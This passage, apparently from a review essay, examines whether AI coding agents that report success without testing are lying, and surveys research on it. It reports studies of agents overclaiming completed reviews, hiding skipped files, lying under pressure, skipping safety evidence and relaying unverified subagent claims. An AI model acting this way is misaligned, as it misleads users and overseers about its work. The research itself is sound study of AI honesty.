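| Definition of deception | Version 1: saw the tests fail | Version 2: no check, no view | Version 3: no check, assumes it is fine | Version 4: faulty tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* | yes | no | no | no |
| Thormann | yes | no | no | no |
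| Ward and colleagues | yes | yes | depends on what else it does | no |
| *AI Deception* (2025) | yes | only as a habit that pays | only as a habit that pays | no |
| Tarsney | yes | yes, if unrun tests count as available information | yes, if unrun tests count as available information | probably not |

All five definitions count the first report and probably none counts the last, so they disagree only about unchecked reports. They disagree partly because they have different purposes. Thormann wants to pick out the systems that could deceive people flexibly and on a large scale, and an agent too lazy to run tests is an unlikely candidate. Tarsney wants a standard for what people read, and a false sentence is no better for the reader if it came from laziness.

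### Can a user trust an agent?

Mark Ryan's *In AI We Trust* (2020) is the usual starting point for the view that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it. Ryan distinguishes three accounts of trust. On the affective account, trusting someone means counting on her good will, which AI cannot have because it has no feelings. On the normative account, it means holding her to what she ought to do, and AI fails this too because nobody can hold it responsible for its actions. On the rational account, it means predicting that she will perform well. AI can meet this standard, but Ryan thinks it describes reliance rather than trust. He concludes that talk of "trustworthy AI", as in the European Union's ethics guidelines, draws attention away from the people who develop and use these systems.

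C. Thi Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* (2022) argues, to the contrary, that people can trust objects, because one kind of trust consists in relying on something without questioning it. A climber doesn't keep asking whether the rope will hold, and would feel something like betrayal if it snapped. Many users clearly treat coding agents this way. They have stopped reading the individual steps, and they build on the final message without questioning it.

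Nguyen may be right about the attitude of trust, but that doesn't settle whether the user with the broken database has a complaint. A rope that snaps hasn't wronged the climber, though if it was badly made, the climber has a complaint against the manufacturer. So one can accept that users trust their agents in Nguyen's sense and still agree with Ryan about where they should direct their resentment.

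A coding agent has a better chance of meeting the conditions in Nickel's account of testimony, which don't include good will. Nickel says people can treat speech as a mere sign of something, just as they can take a person's heavy coat as a sign that it is cold outside. Normally, though, they treat it as coming from an agent who can represent the truth and to whom norms of sincerity and due care apply. A coding agent arguably represents the state of a database, and a user can say what it ought to do before it reports success. It is less clear that the coding agent *owes* her this. A thermostat also ought to read 20 degrees when the room is at 20 degrees, but this "ought" only describes what a thermostat is for.

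Ryder (2026), in *A diagnostic hierarchy of epistemic betrayal in large language models*, tries to avoid such questions by defining betrayal functionally, without reference to mental states or moral intentions. A model commits "epistemic betrayal" if it selects and manages misleading outputs although more transparent ones were available, and if the person receiving them depends on it for knowledge. The definition fits an unchecked report quite well, because the user depends on the agent to know whether the migration works, and the agent could have written "It should work, but I have not run the tests." The definition doesn't depend on whether the agent had a view, so it gives the same result for versions 2 and 3.

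But it isn't obvious why anyone should call this betrayal. On O'Neil's account, trusting someone honours them, and they betray that trust by failing to live up to the honour. It is hard to see how trust could honour an AI agent. Ryder's definition helps find reports that would be betrayals if a person had made them, but it doesn't show that the user can fittingly resent the model.

John Danaher's *Robot Betrayal* (2020) describes three ways a robot can deceive. It can misrepresent something in the outside world, seem to have an ability or inner state that it lacks, or conceal one that it has. Danaher is fairly relaxed about a robot that seems to have feelings, because he thinks consistent behaviour is the only evidence of feelings that anyone has. He worries most about concealment, the only kind he compares to betrayal, as when a household robot turns its eyes away while another sensor goes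 on recording.

All four reports about the migration misrepresent the outside world. The agent with no view also seems to have an opinion that it lacks, but Danaher's tolerance of such appearances shouldn't extend to it, because the log shows that it never looked, which isn't consistent with having an opinion. The agent that saw the tests fail hides a bad result that it does have. So if Danaher is right about what counts as betrayal, the lie is closer to betrayal than the unchecked report is, even when the speaker is a machine.

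### Who did the wrong?

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) points out that deceptive behaviour can do practical harm without any intentionally deceptive mechanism behind it, as even old poker-playing computers did to gamblers. A user who lost a day to a false report can therefore say it harmed her without making any claim about the agent's mind. But a principle like Scanlon's requires someone to take due care, and that could be the agent, the developer that trained the model, or the company that built a product on it.

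The agent wrote the false report, and it can do some of what a wrongdoer should do. It can admit that it never ran the tests, repair the database and tell the user which other reports to doubt. It can't restore the day she lost, and she may suspect that its apology is just something it has learned to produce.

The developer chose what the training rewarded, and it could easily count the false claims in its own models' reports, as Yang and colleagues did for coding agents. The deploying company makes other decisions, such as whether the agent can run tests and how its final message looks. If the company gives the agent no way to run anything and then displays a green tick next to "Done", it is largely responsible for the false impression. A user who told the agent to hurry and skip the tests is partly responsible too.

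Alternatively, the agent may speak on a company's behalf. In *Artificial Speech and Its Authors* (2013), Nickel argued that systems which generate language can author original messages, but that law or convention can assign responsibility for those messages to somebody else. He calls this proxy speech. Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn reach a similar conclusion in *AI Assertion*. They think that to assert something, a system must produce outputs whose function is to describe the world, and the people it deals with must be able to sanction it. Models that developers have trained to be correct may meet the first requirement but fail the second. Such models can still generate proxy assertions for people, and "The migration works" would then be the company's assertion, as a press officer's statement is. The tribunal that heard Jake Moffatt's claim against Air Canada treated the chatbot's words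 similarly.

If the company is the speaker, its state of mind matters. When directors know that a product is dangerous and have an unsuspecting press officer call it safe, the company has lied, although the press officer has not. But nobody at the company has heard of this user's database. Even when the agent saw the tests fail, the company has no view about whether her migration works. It can know, however, how often its agent's reports are false, and in that respect it resembles a contractor who never tests but knows that one migration in five goes wrong.

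This changes the comparison between a lie and an unchecked report. If the user's complaint is against the agent, the lie seems at least a little worse, because the liar knows that she will lose a day. If her complaint is against the company, that difference disappears, because in either case the company let an agent send reports that don't follow the evidence. The company may even have been more careless in the case of the lie, since the failed tests are in the log and a simple automatic check could have compared them with the final message. So the claim that the two reports wrong the user equally is easier to defend if her complaint is against the company. But she is then complaining of negligence in both cases, and can't say that anybody lied to her.

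It also leaves nobody to blame for some false reports. A company might test its agent thoroughly, add the automatic check and still send out one unchecked report in ten thousand. The person who receives it has the same broken database, but the company took reasonable care. If the agent can't owe her anything, nobody has wronged her in a way that deserves blame. She could still ask the company to put things right.

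### What people make of machine lies

Most people seem to accept that machines can lie, though philosophers may deny it. Markus Kneer's *Can a Robot Lie?* (2021) reported an experiment that compared judgements of a human and a robot who told the same kind of lie. Participants attributed an intention to deceive to the robot, called what it said a lie, and blamed it as much as the human.

This doesn't refute Giannakidou and Mari, because people also say that a phone "thinks" it is in Paris. But it does suggest that users who say "It lied to me" are using the ordinary concept of lying, not joking. A story about a lying robot also has to include what the robot detected and what it then said, while the user of a coding agent must work this out from the log, if she has one.

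When people judge whole conversations, the effect on the listener seems to matter a great deal. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) measures deception by how far the listener's beliefs end up from the truth, and reports that this matches human intuitions better than other measures do. An unchecked report or an honest mistake can score as badly as a lie on such a measure.

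Rosero and colleagues used Danaher's three kinds of deception in *Human Perceptions of Social Robot Deception Behaviors* (2024). Each of their 498 participants read one of three stories. In one, a robot caring for a woman with Alzheimer's disease tells her that her dead husband will be home soon. In another, a robot working in a shop complains of pain when it moves furniture. In the third, a cleaning robot secretly films the people in the house. Participants disapproved most of the secret filming and thought it the most deceptive, but many found the lie to the patient justifiable because it spared her pain. They tended to blame the robot's developers or owners for the deceptions they found unacceptable, which roughly matches Ryan's view.

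People who have received false information from a real system have less settled views about who is responsible for it. In *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues surveyed 220 people about misleading answers from ChatGPT and interviewed 12 others. Participants mostly reported oversimplified or outdated information. Their views about responsibility varied with their education and how often they had come across such answers, and many became more cautious afterwards.

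None of these studies asked people to compare a machine that lied with one that failed to check. *Lying About Lying* (2023), by Kantwon Rogers and colleagues, comes closer. In the experiment, 341 people online and another 20 in a laboratory drove a simulated car, taking a friend to hospital in an emergency. A robot assistant falsely told them that its sensors had detected police ahead and advised them to stay under the speed limit. When the drivers arrived and asked why it had given them false information, the robot gave one of five replies. In some it admitted the deception, with or without an explanation, and in one it said only "I am sorry."

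No reply fully restored the drivers' trust, but a bare "I am sorry" did better than the others. The researchers think this is because people assume that a robot giving false information has malfunctioned, unless it tells them otherwise. Among drivers who learned that the robot had deceived them, an explanation of why it had done so worked best. The robot had lied to keep people safe, so the result may not apply to an agent that lied to avoid work. But it suggests that people blame a machine more for lying than for making a mistake, and that they seldom suspect a lie unless told of one. An agent that skipped the tests and says only "Sorry, that was wrong" will probably benefit in the same way, because the user will take its false report for an honest mistake.

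## What developers' rules and tests of AI reports count as a failure

A user who gets "Sorry, that was wrong" from her agent can't tell whether it lied, skipped the tests or made an honest mistake. Developers and researchers can find out more by reading the agent's logs and giving it the same task a hundred times. They still have to decide what counts as a failure, and they disagree about this much as philosophers do.

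### Rules for what a model may say

*Truthful AI* (2021), an early proposal for governing what AI systems say, notes that social norms and laws against defamation, perjury and fraud limit the harm people do by lying. It proposes holding AI systems to more precise standards. They should avoid "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system should have been able to recognise this. A statement can fail this test without proof that the system believed anything or meant to deceive.

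A rule that systems must say only what they believe would leave a loophole, which the proposal calls strategic delusion. A shop's chatbot that sincerely believed the shop's own brand was always the best could keep recommending it without breaking the rule, and the shop would have an incentive not to correct the belief. The same loophole covers the agent in version 3. It skipped the tests and assumed the migration was fine, so its ignorance made its report sincere.

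The negligent-falsehood rule is meant to protect the people who hear the statements from harm, and a system breaks it by making a false statement through lack of care. It resembles the rule in *Hedley Byrne*, but it doesn't require anyone to have suffered a loss. It covers versions 1, 2 and 3 if what a system "should have been able to recognise" includes what it could have learned by running a command. It doesn't cover version 4, in which faulty tests passed.

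Somebody still has to judge which statements were likely to be false. The post *truthfulness standards and credibility*, on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, objects that a standard meant to require truth in practice requires statements that judges find credible. Developers who want to meet the standard with little effort will then aim for credibility. This is a serious problem when the judges see only the statement. Judges can more easily settle whether an agent ran its tests, because there is a log, but they have to read it.

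Anthropic and OpenAI have since published rules for their own models that depend more on what the model believes or intends. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic says that Claude should sincerely assert only what it believes to be true, and should not sound more or less confident than it is. An agent that says the migration works when it has no view on the matter breaks the first requirement. An agent that thinks the migration is probably fine but says flatly that it works breaks the second, so, as under section 526 of the Restatement, nobody has to decide whether "probably fine" is a belief. Anthropic also rules out creating false impressions with technically true statements, such as "None of the tests I ran failed" from an agent that ran none.

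Anthropic discusses care in a different part of the constitution, where it describes a conscientious professional as someone who works carefully even if nobody will check and is honest about what they did and didn't do. An agent that skips the tests and admits it has therefore done poor work but hasn't been dishonest.

Anthropic's reasons for these rules have more to do with listeners. People will need to be able to trust what increasingly capable AI systems tell them, and one model talks to so many people that a lie that seems harmless in a single conversation can damage trust in all the others. The rules are therefore justified by trust, but whether a report breaks them depends mostly on the speaker's mind, as in Chisholm and Feehan's account. This trust is largely the public's, however, so it does not explain why the user with the broken database has a complaint that other people lack.

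Under the 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's guidelines for how its models should behave, a model misleads a user if it intentionally makes untrue statements or deliberately withholds information that would materially change her understanding of the truth. An agent that was merely lazy might meet neither condition. But OpenAI also wants its models to be forthright about their own actions and to tell the user if they have gone against her instructions, intentionally or not. So if she asked for a tested migration and the agent did not test it, the agent should tell her. A developer can check whether it told her without knowing what it intended.

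### Comparing a report with the model's belief

To catch a lie in the strict sense, a tester has to find out what the model believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) does this by asking about the same fact with and without pressure to lie. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a simple proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 per cent. One prompt makes a false answer useful. Other prompts ask about the fact neutrally three times, and for yes-or-no propositions, two indirect questions check that the model's belief is consistent. Another model then identifies the answer each reply commits to, and a program compares the answers.

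If what the model says under pressure differs from its belief, it has lied. If its belief differs from the facts, it is inaccurate, which is scored separately. Ren and colleagues use the standard definition of lying, but they build the speaker's intention into the situations instead of testing for it.

They tested 30 models from early 2025 or before. The ten lying rates they list range from 26.6 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0 per cent for Grok 2. Models trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (minus 0.60). The rates are too old to describe current models, but the pattern is a good reason to score accuracy and honesty separately. A test that counted only false statements would give a model credit for what it knows even if it also lies.

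MASK handles unchecked reports less well. If a model's neutral answers are inconsistent or show that it doesn't know, Ren and colleagues record that it has "no belief" and do not count its statement as a lie. Since a model's honesty score is one minus its lying rate, a model with no beliefs would get a perfect score. This hardly matters for questions about poverty statistics, which models have mostly learned about. But a coding agent can avoid having a belief about a database by not running the tests. A developer who trained agents on a MASK-style test of their work reports might end up with agents that checked less.

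The optimistic agent in version 3 would also pass. If it answered a neutral question with "Yes, the migration worked", its report would match its belief. If it answered "Probably, but I haven't tested it", the judging model would probably treat the answer as non-committal, so there would be no belief for the report to contradict.

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents*, propose that software engineers should treat dishonest claims as a kind of defect, which they call an honesty bug. An honesty bug occurs when a model that has to communicate faithfully makes an explicit claim that conflicts with its own judgement at the time. They define it formally:

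HB(*x*, *y*, *j*) = 1 if F(*x*) = 1 and, for some proposition *p*, S(*j<sub>p</sub>*, *p*) ≠ S(*y*, *p*); otherwise 0.

Here *x* is the task and its context, and *y* is what the model wrote. F(*x*) is 1 if the task calls for faithful communication, so a model that bluffs in Werewolf has no honesty bug. *j<sub>p</sub>* is the model's judgement about *p* when it made its final claim, after any revisions. S is 1 if the judgement or the text affirms *p*, and 0 if it denies *p*.

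Let *p* be the proposition that the migration works. The agent in version 1 judges that it doesn't (0) but writes that it does (1), so it has an honesty bug. The agent in version 4 judges and writes that it works (1 for both), so it has no honesty bug. The agent in version 3 also gets 1 for both if its assumption counts as a judgement, because Xiao and colleagues leave out differences in confidence. The formula doesn't cover version 2, because it applies only when the agent's judgement and text are both definite, and that agent never forms a judgement. So neither unchecked report is an honesty bug unless the agent also writes that it ran the tests.

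Finding out what a model judged is difficult. Xiao and colleagues accept its original "thinking trace", the reasoning text it produced during the task, as direct evidence, but not a summary of that text or a later explanation. Commercial services often don't provide the original trace. Traces can also be incomplete or misleading. The company Cohere reported a case in which a model tried to upload data to an outside address although its trace described responding without using any tools. Testers can question a model afterwards, but its judgment may have changed by then.

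If the log shows a failed test and the report says "All tests passed", but no good evidence of the model's judgement exists, Xiao and colleagues call the report factually incorrect and the verdict on its honesty "inconclusive". This is a sensible verdict for an engineer, because the repair depends on the cause. If the agent's software had dropped the failed test from the model's memory, retraining the model to be honest would not help. The verdict is much less useful to the user. She could have the log in front of her, see the failed test in it, and still be unable to establish that the agent had an honesty bug. (Xiao and colleagues present a plan for research and have not yet measured how often such bugs occur.)

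### Comparing a report with the record

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) define overclaiming as reporting work in a final response that the agent's own transcript shows it did not do. They don't try to establish what the agent thought. Their test, OverclaimBench, has five tasks in which an agent reviews a set of files, for example to audit the security of a billing service or to vet a collection of mathematical proofs. The tools all work, the files fit within what each model can take in at once, and the instructions ask the agent to explain how it scoped its review. A file counts as touched if the agent saw at least one line that appears in no other file.

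Even by this lenient standard, the 12 models left at least one file untouched in 67.9 per cent of 1,140 runs. The agent admitted the gap in 19.6 per cent of these incomplete runs, claimed a complete review in 52.8 per cent, and neither disclosed the gap nor made an explicit false claim in 27.5 per cent. Smyth and colleagues call the last two groups misleading, and together they make up 80.4 per cent of incomplete runs.

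Counting undisclosed gaps as failures greatly changes how individual models compare. Claude Opus 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 59.0 per cent of its incomplete runs but never left a gap undisclosed without such a claim. Grok-4.6 made the false claim in only 9.8 per cent of its incomplete runs but left the gap undisclosed in another 65.9 per cent. Grok looks far more honest if only false claims count, but its final reports would more often mislead a user who relied on them. MASK and the honesty-bug definition leave out omissions, so they would miss most of what went wrong in Grok's reports.

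Smyth and colleagues also planted defects in the files to see what users would lose. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2 per cent of the defects, compared with 32.4 per cent for agents that touched every file. Agents that admitted an incomplete review missed even more, 76.8 per cent. Their reviews were presumably the worst, but the user would know to look further, as she would after a report that said "It should work, but I have not run the tests."

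An overclaim may be an unchecked report rather than a lie. An agent that falsely says "I reviewed every file" can seem to be lying, because the claim is about its own actions and the record of those actions is usually part of the text it is working from. But the agent might write its final message without consulting that record, much as a tired contractor might write up his day from a general impression of it.

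Smyth and colleagues suggest two explanations for overclaims, and only the first makes them look much like lies. Training may have rewarded reports that convinced a grader, including false ones. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that models always did the work they reported, and so never learned the difference between finishing a job and saying it was finished. They would show this only when a job became tedious. OpenAI traced false claims by its earlier model o3 to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful, and tried to fix the problem by rewarding models for admitting failure on impossible tasks. Its later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading in 93.6 per cent of their incomplete runs.

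"The migration works" doesn't mention testing, so the record contradicts it only in version 1. In versions 2 and 3, the agent hasn't reported work it didn't do. If the user had asked for tests, though, its silence about them would be like the undisclosed gaps in OverclaimBench.

Yang and colleagues use a wider criterion. They studied reports from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents, and found false or unsupported claims in more than a third of them. They call a claim unfaithful if the agent's records contradict it, or if it is broader or more certain than those records support. A claim can be faithful without a test, since the agent may have other good evidence that its work is sound. But an agent with only a general expectation about migrations has no such evidence about this one, so both unchecked reports are unfaithful, even if the migration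 worked. This criterion is close to section 526's rule about a missing basis, except that it doesn't depend on what the speaker knows.

Yang and colleagues' results suggest that reports like "The migration works" are the usual problem. In a separate sample of 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported, 69.3 per cent overstated the success of the task. During these disputes, 40.28 per cent of user messages expressed dissatisfaction, compared with 17.90 per cent in other conversations. Some of this difference is inevitable, because the researchers chose conversations in which a user had objected, but the rate was still 30.71 per cent excluding the first objections. They didn't sort the cases by what the agent believed, so we can't tell whether users minded lies more than careless claims.

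They also built an automatic checker that compares a report with the earlier conversation and tool records. On 419 reports, its average score across faithful and unfaithful reports (macro-F1) was 93.06 per cent, about 13 percentage points higher than the same model scored when simply asked to find unfaithful claims. Companies have less excuse for sending users unfaithful reports now that a checker exists.

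Two other research groups use nearly the same criterion but disagree about what to call the failure. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave agents broken tools and missing files, and counted an agent as deceptive if its report indicated success when its actions had not succeeded. The name "upward deception" comes from research on employees who mislead their bosses. When the file-reading tools were disabled, GPT-4.1 answered without mentioning the failure in 27.5 per cent of cases and Kimi K2 in 97.5 per cent. Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, use the same tasks and also compare reports with actions, but they call the result "unfaithfulness" because they don't think a mismatch between report and record is evidence of intentional deception. They seem right, because an agent that guessed a file's contents and, with no intent to deceive, left this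 out of its report would produce the same mismatch.

Xu and colleagues also train a detector on the model's internal states, using examples labelled by comparing reports with records. A high reading therefore means that the report will probably not match the record, but it doesn't show that the agent knows this. When the detector prompted agents to review their own histories, unfaithful reports fell by an average of 40.6 per cent.

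Developers have begun to publish similar checks. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in the system cards for its Claude 5 models, the documents describing how it tested them, and OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among misaligned behaviours in the card for GPT-5.6. The companies' written rules refer to what a model believes or intends, but these categories cover claims that a developer can check against a log.

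### Measuring what the user ends up believing

A log shows what an agent did, but it doesn't show how its report affected the user. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, measure this with a score they call belief misalignment. In their tests one model tries to persuade another, for example to view a house or give money to charity, and the researchers use a model to estimate the listener's beliefs along the way. They compute the score as follows:

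belief misalignment = (‖φ − *b*<sub>end</sub>‖ − ‖φ − *b*<sub>start</sub>‖) / *n*

φ lists the relevant facts, with 1 for true and 0 for false. *b* lists how likely the listener thinks each one is, before and after the conversation, and *n* is the number of messages the speaker sent. The double bars add up the gaps between the facts and the listener's beliefs, so a positive score means that the speaker left the listener further from the truth.

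Suppose the user thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that a migration works, and the agent's report raises this to 95 per cent. If the migration is broken, φ is 0 and the score is 0.95 − 0.80 = 0.15, whether the agent lied, skipped the tests or trusted faulty ones. If the agent lied but the migration works, φ is 1 and the score is 0.05 − 0.20 = −0.15, so the lie counts as an improvement. If the user distrusts the agent and ignores its report, the score is 0 in all these cases.

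Abdulhai and colleagues asked 20 people to rate how deceptive the speakers were in 60 of these conversations. Of the five measures they compared, belief misalignment correlated most strongly with the ratings, at 0.788. The amount the listener's beliefs changed, in any direction, came second at 0.738. The correlation for the number of false statements was only 0.609.

In these conversations the researchers gave the speaker the true facts, such as the real features of the house. Among speakers who all have the facts, the one who leaves the listener most misinformed will naturally look the most deceptive. The raters did not judge anyone who had made an honest mistake or hadn't checked. So the result doesn't show that people judge deception by its effect on the listener and not by the speaker's mind, or that the raters would have called the agent in version 4 a deceiver.

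Belief misalignment may be more useful for training agents than for judging them. Abdulhai and colleagues trained a small model to keep its belief misalignment score low in the house-selling task. It scored 0.11, compared with 0.49 for a standard version, but was less successful at the task. An agent that didn't know whether its migration had worked could keep its score low only by finding out or by warning the user. Training it to say only what it believes would not give it this reason to check.

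Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, also take the user's side, but they ask what she expected. They collected 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and looked for cases in which an agent departed from a user's expectations about how it should carry out a task. The lie counts as a failure, because falsely claiming to have done something is such a departure. The honest mistake seems not to count, since being unable to solve a coding problem doesn't. The unchecked reports presumably count if the user expected tests. When 73 experienced users rated such failures, they considered the most severe ones the hardest to notice, so a developer who relies on complaints will probably undercount the most severe failures.

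The next table shows what the main tests would record for the four reports that the migration works.

| Test | Version 1: saw the tests fail | Version 2: no check, no view | Version 3: no check, assumes it is fine | Version 4: faulty tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASK | lie | no belief, so not a lie | honest, or no belief | honest but inaccurate |
| Honesty bugs | bug if the judgement is known, otherwise inconclusive | no bug | no bug | no bug |
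| OverclaimBench | overclaim | undisclosed gap if the user asked for tests | undisclosed gap if the user asked for tests | no failure |
| SWE-chat study | unfaithful | unfaithful unless other evidence supports it | unfaithful unless other evidence supports it | faithful |
| Belief misalignment | depends only on the user's beliefs | same score | same score | same score |

### Do agents choose not to check?

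An unchecked report, as defined here, comes from a speaker who *chose* not to check, and none of these tests shows that an agent made such a choice. An agent that leaves a file unopened may have decided to skip it or may just have moved on. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) makes the choice explicit in an experiment called SAFE. A model is about to deploy a system in a field such as healthcare or fraud detection, and must either inspect the safety evidence or skip it and deploy. A successful deployment earns 100 points, a failure after launch loses 150, and cancelling earns nothing. Tafveez varied how likely and how serious a problem was, how many points the model lost by looking, and how the evidence was presented.

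The models behaved very differently. Claude Opus 4.8 inspected the evidence 96.3 per cent of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 72.3 per cent, GPT-5.5 68.4 per cent and o3 48.3 per cent. Cost mattered a great deal. In a separate set of 50 situations, all four models always looked when looking was free. When it cost 60 points, Opus looked 72 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 33 per cent, Sonnet 32 per cent and o3 only 18 per cent. (Tafveez chose some of these situations because models had often skipped the evidence in them, so the rates aren't typical.)

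Skipping a check that deducts many points can be reasonable. Suppose that every hidden problem would cause a failure, and that a model cancels whenever it finds one. If *p* is the chance of a problem and checking deducts *c* points, skipping the check earns 100 − 250*p* points on average and checking earns 100 − 100*p* − *c*. Checking therefore earns more when *c* is less than 150*p*, which is 15 points at a 10 per cent chance of a problem and 105 points at 70 per cent. A model that only maximises its average points would skip a 60-point check in the first case and make it in the second.

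The models didn't behave like this. Raising the chance of a problem from 10 to 70 per cent increased inspection by at most 21 percentage points, even though the models nearly always explained skipping by weighing expected costs and benefits. They responded much more to how serious the problem would be. For o3, inspection rose from 15 per cent for negligible problems to 89 per cent for severe ones. This is reasonable, since a documentation error is hardly worth looking for. But o3 still skipped the evidence about 47 per cent of the time when told there was a 70 per cent chance of a problem. By Sarch's standard, a person who did this when the harm was serious and the check was easy could well be wilfully ignorant.

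Tafveez also looked for strategic ignorance, in which people avoid information because knowing it would oblige them to act, but he found little sign of it. His classifier labelled none of the explanations for skipping evidence as strategic ignorance. When looking was expensive, GPT-5.5 and Opus looked more often if told that they would have to fix any problem they found. The model o3 was a partial exception, since removing the duty to fix problems changed its decision in 64 per cent of the selected cases in which it had skipped the evidence.

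On this evidence, models that skip checks seem more like a contractor who wants to save effort than one who is afraid of what the tests will show. Under *Derry v Peek*, that difference could decide whether a human in their place had committed fraud. But the evidence is weak. A model's explanation may leave out the real reason for its choice. The classifier also labelled an explanation as expected value whenever it compared expected values, and every prompt invited that comparison by supplying the numbers. The models in SAFE also didn't have to tell anyone that the system was safe, and someone who skips a check and says so has not given an unchecked report.

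An agent that hands part of a job to another agent, called a subagent, may also pass on claims that it had no part in checking. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, which acknowledges that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". In an experiment with six models, they found that requiring the use of subagents made complete reviews more common. However, between 83 and 100 per cent of the reviews that were still incomplete did not disclose the gap, depending on the model.

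An agent that relays a subagent's claim may well believe it, and so would pass a test of sincerity. It also has some basis for its report, unlike the agent that skipped the tests. Whether taking the subagent's word is reasonable care depends on how often subagents are wrong and how easily the agent could check. But an agent that presents the claim as its own finding doesn't tell the user that it is relying on a subagent. A builder who tells a client that his electrician has finished the wiring, without inspecting it, at least lets the client know whose word he is taking.
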